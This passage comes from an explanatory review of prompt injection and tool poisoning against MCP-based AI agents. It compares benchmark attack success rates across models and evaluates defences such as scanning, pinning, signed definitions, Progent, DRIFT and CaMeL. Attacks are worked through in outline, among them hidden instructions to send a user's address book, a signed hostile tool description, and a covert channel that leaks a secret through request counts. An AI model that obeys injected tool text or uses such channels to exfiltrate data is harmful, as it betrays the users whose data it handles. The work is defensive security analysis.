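The success rates of other attacks varied widely, even within one category. Poisoned descriptions that redirected the agent to a different tool succeeded 70.6 percent of the time, while other forms of tool poisoning averaged 19.1 percent. Ten of the thirteen models resisted some kinds of attack well and others badly, as in MCP Security Bench.

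The attacks' success rate also varied by setting, from 30.3 percent in web search to 46.6 percent in finance. Zong and colleagues suggest that the agents got further with the financial tasks, which gave the attacks more opportunities to take effect.

### The trade-off between usefulness and defence

Zong and colleagues found that models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks (r = −0.572, p = 0.041). Differences in task success account for about a third of the variation in how well the models resisted attacks. With only thirteen models, this is moderate evidence of a trade-off, and there are clear exceptions. GPT-4o, for example, completed the fewest tasks, yet more attacks succeeded against it than against most of the other models.

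They attribute the trade-off to instruction-following, since a model trained to carry out tool instructions precisely will also carry out malicious ones. Another possible explanation is that weaker agents fail before an attack can take effect. An agent that gives up after two steps never reads a malicious result in the fifth, so it would look safe without being any more cautious. This explanation fits what Zong and colleagues say about finance.

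The way the benchmark measures task success probably doesn't create the trade-off. Nearly half of its attacks aim to make the user's task fail, so a vulnerable model should complete fewer tasks, which would push the correlation in the opposite direction.

The researchers also tried adding a short safety warning to the user's request. It lowered the average attack success rate only from 39.9 to 38.7 percent, which could be chance. The warning helped against obviously dangerous actions, lowering the success rates for stealing login details and for running malicious code by more than 21 percentage points each. But it raised the success rate of attacks with look-alike tools by 9 points. A warning may be of little use when the agent has to choose between two similar tools.

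### The Gray Swan benchmark

Many of the figures for newer models come from their developers. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection that the security company Gray Swan built with help from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers.

The benchmark has 28 scenarios, in which an agent writes code, operates a computer or uses other tools. Human participants looked for text that would make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, delete files or make an unwanted payment. Gray Swan and its partners then kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The card gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

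| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. This should favour the competitors, if anything. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison and could prepare its models for this kind of test.

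The benchmark covers only malicious text in what an agent reads during a task, so a good score doesn't prove that a model would resist a poisoned tool description. In MCP Security Bench, GPT-5 almost never obeyed tool results that used impersonation, but it followed nearly half the malicious tool descriptions. Opus 4.8 did well on both kinds of test, with an attack success rate of 1.5 percent in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, which didn't test Opus 5.

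Such benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Anthropic stopped reporting Gray Swan's previous benchmark because Anthropic's own models had scored close to the maximum for several releases. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had reported the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection test, but Opus 5 then scored better than Mythos 5 on the new benchmark.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are all newer than the models in the table, so the ranking may no longer hold.

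Comparisons between companies are also difficult because developers don't publish the same tests. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included no equivalent of the test that an outside company, Promptfoo, ran on the model. Promptfoo's jailbreaks succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at first and 78.5 percent in conversations with several turns.

### Why the number of attempts matters

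A model that usually resists attacks may still fail if the attacker keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan test with especially strong attacks. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, then ten attempts would succeed

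1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

or 38 percent of the time, and a hundred would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The measured rates are lower, and the gap is widest at a hundred attempts. Some targets therefore gave way easily while others held out however often the attacker tried.

Anthropic's tests of computer use show the same thing more clearly. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54 percent of all attempts succeeded against Opus 5 when it reasoned first. All fifteen or so successes came from a single scenario, where about one attempt in thirteen worked. If the successes had been spread evenly, the attacker would have broken about nine of the scenarios at least once. The average therefore understates the risk for users in that one scenario and overstates it for everyone else.

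The number of attempts a real attacker gets depends on the attack. Someone who repeatedly sends malicious e-mails to one person risks detection, but someone who puts up a malicious web page gets a new attempt whenever an agent reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack works 0.2 percent of the time, it will succeed against about 20 of them, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which ones.

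### Attackers who adapt

The Gray Swan benchmark uses fixed attacks, so even an attacker allowed 15 attempts cannot learn from failures. A developer can also train a model against known attacks, and the model would then do better on a fixed test even if a slightly different attack still worked. Anthropic warns that such tests can give a false sense of security.

It therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks based on how models respond. For browsers, Anthropic has its own test with attacks by professional security testers. The table below shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. "Protected" means that probes were switched on to look for injected instructions in tool results. In the browser test, a second classifier could also block dangerous calls.

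| Model | Coding | Coding, protected | Computer use | Computer use, protected | Browser | Browser, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 3.70% | 0% |

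Mythos 5 was among the most robust models in the coding test, but nearly a third of the browser attacks succeeded against it. The tests used different attackers and scenarios, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. Still, a company that judged Mythos 5 by the coding result alone would have badly underestimated the browser risk.

The coding test is also less adaptive than it sounds, because Shade learned its attacks on earlier models and Anthropic then used them on the new ones. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 itself might do better. Even so, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, which looks much worse than a rate of 0.56 percent.

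In other respects, the tests are harder on the agent than real attacks are. The attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets up to 200 attempts at each, while real attackers usually don't know exactly how a victim's agent works. Earlier cards also included results from a contest in which outsiders attacked the latest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

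The zeros in the browser test are impressive, but they come from 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. If those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the result would still be compatible with a weakness in up to about 2 percent of situations, and attackers don't choose situations at random. The result led to optimistic headlines, such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though The Decoder also recalled that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

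In addition, the rates of zero are for Anthropic's own products with all their safeguards switched on. A developer who connects the same model to tools without these safeguards gets the unprotected rate, which was 3.70 percent for Opus 5 in the browser test.

### Are more capable models easier to attack?

MCPTox concluded in 2025 that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, and MCP Security Bench reported similar results. Shaikh and Montaruli's results show that this isn't a general rule. Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were among the most capable models they tested and had the three lowest rates. The rates for Anthropic's newer models were roughly a tenth of those for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

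OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family also contradicts the rule. Sol, its most capable model, was the hardest to attack on the Gray Swan benchmark.

Mistral's models fit the older finding better. Twice as many attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 3 as against its predecessor, Large 2, and more succeeded against it than against the much smaller Ministral. Vulnerability changed in different directions for Anthropic's and Mistral's models, which suggests that neither capability nor release date alone determines it.

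Evidence about the effect of reasoning is just as mixed. Reasoning made Qwen3 much more vulnerable in MCPTox, but Zong and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning and other models. With Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 17.4 to 7.0 percent in Anthropic's coding test but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in the browser test. Reasoning can apparently help a model notice an attack in one setting and carry out the attacker's instructions in another.

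Making a model more capable can probably either increase or reduce its vulnerability. A weak model may be unable to follow a complicated hidden instruction, so improving it makes more attacks possible. Once a model can follow such instructions, its vulnerability depends on whether the developer has trained it to disregard instructions from the wrong source. Shaikh and Montaruli consider differences in this training the most plausible reason for the gaps between providers, though they note that models also differ in how they process text and long contexts.

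It is less clear whether the better models detect where a text came from or only recognise familiar attacks, a distinction Ye and colleagues make. Anthropic's adaptive tests help distinguish the two, because new attacks should succeed against a model that only recognises old ones. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in those tests, which suggests that it does more than recognise familiar attacks. But Mythos 5's results in the browser test suggest that good resistance in one setting doesn't always carry over to another.

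### Attacks outside the laboratory

These success rates don't measure how likely a user is to suffer an attack, which also depends on how often agents encounter malicious text. Even a vulnerable model will seldom cause harm if only one in a million tool results contains an attack, but an agent that reads strangers' e-mails all day needs far better protection.

The known cases, such as the Postmark look-alike and the npm malware, show that the threat is real but not how common it is. Microsoft's account of attacks on business agents in 2026 gives no numbers either.

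Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which 40.55 percent required no authentication. They also cite the security company OX Security, which identified 14 registered vulnerabilities in MCP software, including some that let an attacker run code on another computer. Both figures measure exposure rather than attacks. An open server may hold nothing valuable, and many attacks in this field need no software vulnerability.

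Victims may also have trouble recognising an attack carried out through an agent, because everything they can see may look normal, as in the Postmark case and Microsoft's invoice example. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

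## Checking what tools say about themselves

An attack through an agent can be hard to recognise afterwards, so many defences try to stop it before the agent uses a tool. They examine the tool's metadata for suspicious text, check who wrote the metadata and whether it has changed, or compare it with the tool's code.

### Scanning for suspicious text

The simplest defence is a scanner that reads a tool's metadata when the agent first loads it. Shaikh and Montaruli built one with three rules, none of which needs a language model. They tested it on their 45 attacks and on 125 honest descriptions from ten MCP servers, including GitHub's:

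| What the rule flags | Attacks flagged | Honest descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A command followed by a tool name or web address | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of these | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The first rule accounted for every detection, and the other two added only false alarms. The encoding rule looked for two common formats, but the encoded attacks used a different one. The length rule conflicts with Anthropic's advice to developers to write detailed descriptions.

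Some of the 25 attacks that the scanner missed had nothing suspicious in the description, because the hostile text arrived in a tool's result. Others phrased the instruction as a policy, used invisible characters or were in a language other than English. Six of the nine honest descriptions that the scanner wrongly flagged were advising the model to use another tool on the same server, such as a better one for reading text files.

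A scanner of this kind also can't detect a description that is merely false or persuasive. More sophisticated detectors did no better against ToolHijacker, whose descriptions contain no command for them to detect.

### What a scanner's alarms mean

Scanning takes almost no computing time, but someone has to deal with the alarms. At a false-positive rate of 7.2 percent, 1,000 honest tools produce 72 false alarms. How many real ones come with them depends on how common hostile tools are. With h hostile tools for every 1,000 honest ones, and a scanner that catches 44.4 percent of them, the share of alarms that are real is

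0.444h ÷ (0.444h + 72)

| Hostile tools per 1,000 honest ones | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 72 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 72 | 6% |
| 100 | 44 | 56 | 72 | 38% |

Real alarms would outnumber false ones only if there were more than about 162 hostile tools per 1,000 honest ones. If hostile tools are rare, almost every alarm a person checks will be false, and they may soon stop looking carefully. Using only the first rule would reduce the false alarms to 48 and keep all 20 detections, but an attacker could then encode instructions freely.

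These numbers are rough. Nine false alarms in 125 descriptions could reflect a true rate of about 4 to 13 percent, and descriptions from well-known servers may not be typical. The detection rate was measured on attacks that nobody had adapted to the scanner. Shaikh and Montaruli consider scanning a partial control that makes the most direct attacks harder, and recommend combining it with other checks.

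### Pinning an approved description

Pinning detects changes to a tool's definition without interpreting the text. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does. Whenever the client fetches the definition again, it computes a new hash and compares the two. If they differ, it blocks the tool or asks the user to approve it again.

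Checking each tool's definition against a stored hash would have caught the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration. The hash has to cover the whole definition, because Kosman showed that a parameter's name alone can carry an attack. It also makes sense to hash each tool separately, since a server may legitimately offer more tools to a user with more permissions.

The maintainers of the official MCP software kit rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's report on changed tool descriptions, arguing that the attacker would control any notification of a change. That is a good reason not to rely on notifications, but a client can detect changes without them by comparing the text of the descriptions.

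Pinning can't help if the description was already malicious when the user approved it. It also misses changes to the code behind an unchanged description, as in the Postmark look-alike, where the theft needed no new parameter. Its main inconvenience is extra approvals. Correcting a spelling mistake triggers the same alert as adding a malicious instruction, so the client would need to show the user exactly what changed.

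### Signed definitions

A pin shows that a description has not changed, but not who wrote it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that lets clients check who published a tool. The publisher creates a pair of cryptographic keys and uses the private one to sign the tool's complete definition: its name, description, schema, version number and the permissions it needs. Clients use the public key to check the signature before they show the tool to the user or the model. They can hide or block any tool whose signature is missing or invalid.

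Every change to a tool's definition requires a new version, a new signature and new approval from the user. The client also stores a hash of each approved version. If the text has changed but the version number hasn't, the client treats this as tampering and asks for approval again. A more elaborate form of the design has a central identity provider that vouches for publishers and can revoke their credentials after an attack.

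Bhatt and colleagues say that signing counters tool poisoning, by which they mean a malicious tool posing as a trusted one. Signing works well against that because an impostor can't produce the real publisher's signature without stealing the key. It does much less against tool poisoning in the usual sense, where the publisher's own description contains hidden instructions.

Signing can also miss changes to a tool's code. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, a wallpaper tool originally only downloads pictures. Its publisher later changes the code on the server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial information, but keeps the same version number. ETDI can include a hash of the tool's programming interface, which would reveal a change in the requests the tool accepts, but the wallpaper tool could start searching documents without such a change. Stopping it would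 require enforcing the tool's permissions while it runs.

The proposal is a design with example software, and Bhatt and colleagues report no measurements of how well it works. They expect that publishers would have to manage keys, clients would need extra time to check signatures, and users would face more requests for approval. Signing also protects few people until many publishers and clients adopt it. Shaikh and Montaruli also recommend signed definitions, and *AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) lists them among the defences that researchers have proposed for MCP.

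### A signed description that is still hostile

Suppose an attacker publishes a tool for looking up museum opening hours, and a client uses both signing and pinning:

1. The attacker creates a key pair and signs version 1.0. Its description contains an instruction to include the user's address book in every request.
2. The client checks the signature. It is valid, because the attacker really did write this text.
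3. The client has no earlier version on record, so it asks the user for approval. The user sees a sensible name and a request for internet access, and agrees.
4. The client stores the hash and gives the description to the model.
5. The next day, the client fetches the definition again. The signature is valid and the hash matches, so the client raises no alarm, and the model reads the same instruction again.

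Every check worked correctly. The signature shows that the holder of a particular key wrote the description and that nobody has altered it since, but an attacker can sign a hostile description too. The list of permissions doesn't help either, because the tool never opens the address book itself. The agent reads it and passes on the contents.

A signature is more useful once someone has discovered the attack, because clients can then reject everything signed with the same key, including the publisher's other tools. But if a new identity is easy to create, the attacker can return with another key, just as an attacker with several accounts could get around the limit on publishers in the ToolFlood test.

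### Descriptions written from the code

Signing and pinning both accept and protect the publisher's own description. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead discards it and generates a new one from the tool's code. This also counters exaggeration. The paper's example is two real MCP servers that look up programming documentation. One tool's description praises it heavily and strongly encourages models to use it for any task involving code, so a model may choose it even when the user has explicitly asked for the other.

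The system has three stages. The first finds the code that runs when an agent calls the tool, and removes everything else. This prevents mistakes such as saying a paper search tool can filter by year when the code for that filter exists but the tool never uses it.

In the second stage, a language model writes a summary, a list of functions and a schema. An attacker could try to influence this model through the code, so the system first deletes all comments and shortens long names to 20 characters. Another model then removes promotional words from the names.

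The third stage tests the new description. The system turns each claim into a small task, has an agent carry it out with the tool, and deletes claims that turn out to be false. In one case, the draft description of a spreadsheet tool included a claim that the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, so the system corrected the description.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. Agents completed 4.3 percent more tasks on average with the generated descriptions than with the originals. Each description took 25.7 seconds and cost 1.3 cents to generate. At that rate, 1,000 tools would cost about $13 and take around seven hours if the system processed them one at a time. The new descriptions also made the agents' later work about 4 percent more expensive.

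The descriptions were less effective at revealing poor security. When the researchers added inferior copies of tools, agents chose copies with one important function disabled 18.8 percent of the time, copies with two disabled 14.5 percent of the time, and copies with their security checks removed 41.6 percent of the time. An agent trying to read a file may have little reason to care about a missing security check, even if the description is accurate.

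The researchers also simulated an attacker who kept changing the names in a tool's code to get a better description. Over 15 rounds, the attacker's success rate moved between 44.7 and 67.4 percent without rising steadily. Ye, Zhang and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but an attacker could publish the version that did best.

The system needs the source code, so it can't check tools that run on someone else's server. Ye, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the code does nothing malicious, reasoning that antivirus programs and code scanners can catch malicious tools. But in the MalTool tests, such scanners missed many of them. An accurate summary of the Postmark look-alike's code should have mentioned the blind copy, but Ye and Zhang's team didn't test such cases.

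An agent can also inspect the code itself. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested a malicious tool that was described as reporting a computer's status but ran the attacker's commands. Without a warning, agents failed to refuse it in 90.6 percent of runs. A label with instructions to read the tool's code first, and not to use the tool if they couldn't, reduced this to 9.4 percent. A label with instructions only to verify where the tool came from was much less effective, which supports the point that knowing a tool's origin is different from knowing it is safe.

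However, the label was only text, and other text could counteract it. When the agent's memory contained a false record that the user had approved the tool, the failure rate rose back to 61.7 percent. Han concludes that such labels can supplement permissions, isolation and human review but not replace them.

### Review by registries

A registry can check tools better than a single user can. It can compare a publisher's new version with the previous one, notice when one publisher floods a category with tools, and withdraw a tool for everyone at once.

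The number of tools makes them difficult to check. Li, Qiao and Gao found 367,174 tools in five public registries. If nearly all of them are described honestly, a scanner with a false-positive rate of 7.2 percent would raise about 26,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking these alarms would take one person more than two years of full-time work, and new versions of the tools would keep arriving.

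Many MCP servers run on their publishers' own computers and send their definitions directly to the client, so a publisher can also change a definition after a registry has reviewed it. A registry could publish a hash of the definition it approved, and clients could check the definition they receive against it. Withdrawing a downloadable tool doesn't remove copies that are already installed, as the Postmark case showed.

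### What the MCP specification requires

The Model Context Protocol specification has few firm rules about trusting tool metadata. According to its overview, clients should consider descriptions of a tool's behaviour untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The page on tools makes this binding only for annotations, such as read-only labels. It doesn't require clients to scan, pin or verify the ordinary description that the model reads, and it lets them decide which servers to trust.

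Even a server's name is weak evidence of which server it is. The Model Context Protocol page on tools warns that server names aren't necessarily unique and that clients shouldn't rely on them to tell tools apart. It also makes servers responsible for sanitising what their tools return, but a malicious server can skip this step, so the rule protects users only against careless code on honest servers.

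In March 2026, the protocol's maintainers explained on their blog why annotations have so little force (Model Context Protocol, 2026). During the original discussion, one of the protocol's inventors had asked how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. Another participant wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

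The cautious default is to treat a tool without annotations as potentially destructive, but clients vary in how strictly they apply it. The maintainers say that most clients treat installation as proof of trust. Five proposals for new or related labels were open at the time, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. Such labels could help a client detect when a session combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. But the maintainers point out that a malicious server can put false information in any label, so anyone who needs a guarantee against data theft has to use network controls or isolation.

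### The revision of 28 July 2026

The July revision mainly made MCP easier to run on a large scale. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement presents the removal of sessions as its main feature. Several other changes affect what a client can check:

- A server must now offer the same tools on every connection, although the list can still depend on the user's permissions. An honest server therefore won't show a reviewer one list and an ordinary user with the same permissions another.
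- Tool lists carry a time limit for reuse. The client may read the same text for longer, but the server sets the limit and can send a different description when it expires.
- Schemas can now be more complex and refer to definitions stored elsewhere. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, software must not fetch external definitions automatically. Otherwise, part of a schema could change while the text that the client had pinned stayed the same.
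- Servers can supply interactive pages through an extension called MCP Apps. Tools declare the templates for these pages in advance, so the application can review them before anything runs.
- Clients must check which authorisation server a login response came from, if the response includes this information. This makes it harder to trick a client into sending credentials to the wrong place.

None of the listed changes to the Model Context Protocol provides a way to tell whether a description is honest, and a malicious server can ignore the rules for servers. The list includes nothing on signing, pinning or vetting descriptions. The warning about annotations was already in the November 2025 specification.

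Akamai, a security company, says the revision ends the hijacking of protocol sessions and unexpected requests from servers, but leaves developers to build important security boundaries themselves. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) makes a similar argument about the identifiers that now replace sessions. Because these are ordinary text, an attacker who can read or insert text may be able to misuse them. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that servers check the caller's permissions on every call, which would prevent much of this misuse.

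### OWASP and government guidance

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes tool poisoning in its 2025 top ten for MCP as MCP03. Shaikh and Montaruli trace two of their attack classes to that entry: instructions hidden in a schema, and attacks on how parameters get their values. OWASP therefore does not limit tool poisoning to the description field. Its separate list for language model applications ranks prompt injection first.

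In May 2026, the US National Security Agency published guidance on designing secure systems with MCP. According to Kale, the agency warned that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also issued a warning about MCP that month. David C wrote in a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. If that is right, screening metadata can reduce successful attacks but can't rule them out.

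### Who should be responsible

The organisations that rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports mostly assigned responsibility to someone else. There is a reasonable case for and against each candidate.

A rule in the MCP specification would apply to everyone who implements it. Shaikh and Montaruli want the specification to require a label that separates descriptions for people from instructions to the model, and to require clients to pin approved text. A malicious server would fill in the label falsely, as it would with annotations. Pinning avoids this problem because the client compares the current text with the approved version. The specification could make pinning mandatory, although its maintainers say the protocol itself can't enforce its security principles. Since July, a proposal to change the standard can't become final without a matching test in the official test suite, so developers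 could check whether a client complied.

Every tool description passes through the framework, which could easily compute a hash of it to detect changes. LangChain objects that its library should only pass text on. That is a good argument against rewriting descriptions or blocking them because an unreliable scanner flagged them, but a much weaker one against warning that a description has changed.

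The choice of model made the largest difference in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, probably because the models' developers trained them differently. But a model normally has no access to a tool's code or to the description the user approved earlier, so even a very resistant model can't recognise a false claim that reads like a true one.

**The person who installs the tool** decides whether it is worth the risk. A company with a security team can vet a server, as deepset expects, but an individual usually can't. Ye, Zhang and colleagues note that without inspecting the code, even experts struggle to judge whether the tool's description is accurate.

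The developer of the host, the application that the user sees, is the strongest candidate to implement pinning. The host already fetches the tool definitions and records what the user approved, and it can prompt the user for approval again when a definition changes.

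## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Scanning and signing can't catch every hostile description, and even the most resistant models sometimes follow one. Other defences are therefore designed to limit what the agent can do once hostile text reaches the model. Most of them apply the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should get only the permissions it needs for its current job.

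### What an attacker needs to steal data

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: accessing private data, reading text that an attacker may have written, and sending data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. For example, an agent that reads strangers' e-mails can't leak private data if it has no way to contact anyone.

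A single package of tools can supply all three abilities, as GitHub's MCP server did. More often, the combination arises when a user connects tools from several publishers. The ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can be used to do this, even if it only loads an image.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Because the third property includes changes, the rule also covers attacks that delete files or make unwanted payments without sending data out.

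The museum request needs all three, since the agent reads a web page, opens the address book and sends an e-mail. A developer could limit the search to trusted sites, have the user type in Ana's address, or ask the user to confirm the e-mail. An agent can also change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it could do its research on the open web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens any private files.

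Meta's examples of untrusted input are e-mails and web content. But a tool description written by an unknown publisher is also untrusted, and the agent reads it in every session. A programming agent that opens only its company's files would appear to satisfy the rule, but adding a single tool from a public registry would put a stranger's text into its context.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, removes one of the three abilities by restricting outgoing network requests. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the mode's main strength is that no language model decides what data may leave. Injected text can still distort an answer, and users lose some functionality. OpenAI's security chief recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk.

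### Progent: rules on individual calls

An agent can't do without its e-mail tool when the user wants to send an e-mail. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a program between the agent and its tools that checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule applies to one tool and can restrict its arguments, for instance by allowing e-mails to only one address. The program blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent, so that it can carry on with the user's task. Persuasive text has no effect on this check because no language model takes part in it.

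A language model does write the rules, since the calls that are safe depend on the task. It drafts the first set from the user's request and the list of tools, and proposes changes as results come in. Those results may be hostile, so another program compares the old rules with the new ones. This is an SMT solver, which can prove whether a set of logical conditions can ever hold. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, then new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

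A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new rules would allow anything the old ones blocked, the change is an expansion and needs approval from the user or from a setting the user has chosen.

The museum request could run as follows, with rules made up for this example:

1. The rule-writing model allows a search for the museum's hours, a lookup of Ana in the address book, and an e-mail to any address, because it doesn't know Ana's address yet.
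2. The agent looks up Ana. The model narrows the e-mail rule to her address, and the change takes effect at once.
3. The agent runs the search. The museum's page contains a hidden instruction to send all the user's contacts to an outside address.
4. The agent obeys and asks for the whole address book. Progent blocks the call, and also blocks an e-mail to the outside address.
5. The hidden text may also deceive the rule-writing model, which then proposes to allow the outside address. The solver classifies this as an expansion, and the user can refuse it.
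6. The agent sends the hours to Ana.

If the agent had searched before looking up Ana, the e-mail rule would still have allowed messages to any address when the agent read the hostile page. The model could leave e-mail out of the first set of rules, but adding it later would require approval.

Several things would still get through:

- False opening hours on the page would reach Ana, since every call involved is legitimate.
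- The rules don't restrict the message text, so the agent could include private information that Ana shouldn't see.
- A malicious address book could return the attacker's address as Ana's. Progent would then restrict all e-mail to the attacker's address.
- An e-mail tool that secretly copies messages, like the Postmark look-alike, would receive a call with perfectly correct arguments.

Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. The attacks were hostile text in tool results. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent without making the agent much less useful. The researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5 percent, and human review of the rules reduced it to zero.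 Progent also lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks, from 6.8 to 0.5 percent.

On Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining successes came from malicious tools that closely resembled legitimate ones and seemed relevant to the task. Shi, He and colleagues think that even a person couldn't reliably spot these without knowing which tools to trust.

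Progent's developers assume that the attacker controls what tools return, but the model that writes the rules takes the list of tools as trusted input. A poisoned tool description can therefore influence the rules before Progent enforces them.

### DRIFT: a plan that can change

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) also has a model set limits before the agent reads any outside text. The model writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, plus a checklist of what each argument may contain and where its value should come from. The checklist is meant to catch attacks that keep the expected call but change an argument, such as a flight's destination.

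Real tasks often depart from the plan, so DRIFT sorts unplanned calls by risk. It allows calls that only read data. For calls that change data or contact a third party, a language model checks whether they fit the user's request, and if they don't, DRIFT prompts the user. A separate component looks for instructions in tool results that conflict with the request and masks them before they enter the agent's memory.

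The researchers added these parts one at a time to an agent running GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Setup | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7% | 63.6% |
| Fixed plan | 2.1% | 43.2% |
| Plan that can change | 5.4% | 58.5% |
| Plan that can change, with masking | 1.4% | 57.3% |

With a fixed plan, the agent was secure but completed about a third fewer tasks, mostly failing on those that needed three or more calls. Letting the plan change recovered most of the lost tasks but made the agent somewhat less secure. Adding masking then made it more secure than it had been with the fixed plan. When the researchers designed attacks to get past the masking component, the attack success rate rose only to about 2 percent.

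Tool descriptions can carry injections into the planning stage, which Li, Liu and colleagues describe as free of injection risk. Tool results pose no such risk at that stage because they don't exist yet. Exempting read operations from checks is also riskier when the tool itself is hostile, because whoever runs the tool receives the arguments.

### CaMeL: keeping data away from the planner

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) that divides the work between two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes the plan, but never reads what the tools return. A quarantined model reads web pages, e-mails and other untrusted material, but can't call tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks this against security rules before every tool call.

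For the museum request, the plan would be to search, have the quarantined model extract the hours, look up Ana and send the message. The hidden instruction on the museum's page reaches only the quarantined model, which can return wrong hours but can't add a step to the plan. If a plan takes a recipient's address from a web page, the interpreter can trace the address to an untrusted source and block private data from being sent there.

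The privileged model has to plan the whole task in advance, which it can't do for a request like "Do what Ana asks in her last e-mail", because the necessary steps are in the e-mail. When Li, Liu and colleagues ran several defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, all of them did poorly and CaMeL completed no tasks. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 35.4 percent of its tasks while under attack, compared with 50.9 percent for DRIFT. CaMeL also used about seven times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and DRIFT about three times as many.

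Data can also leak indirectly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a plan that repeats a harmless web request N times, where N is a secret number. No single request contains the secret, but whoever runs the website can learn it by counting the requests.

### Why a guarantee differs from a low rate

Published defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them. A low attack success rate covers only the attacks that the researchers tried, and attackers can look for others. Willison therefore considers a product that stops 95 percent of attacks a failure by web security standards. Random faults might continue to get through 5 percent of the time, but attackers will concentrate on the attacks that work.

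Progent guarantees that the set of allowed tool calls can't grow without approval, whatever text the model reads. This follows from how the checking program works, so a cleverer injection doesn't weaken it. StruQ and SecAlign rely on training, so only testing them on a sample of attacks can show how often they work.

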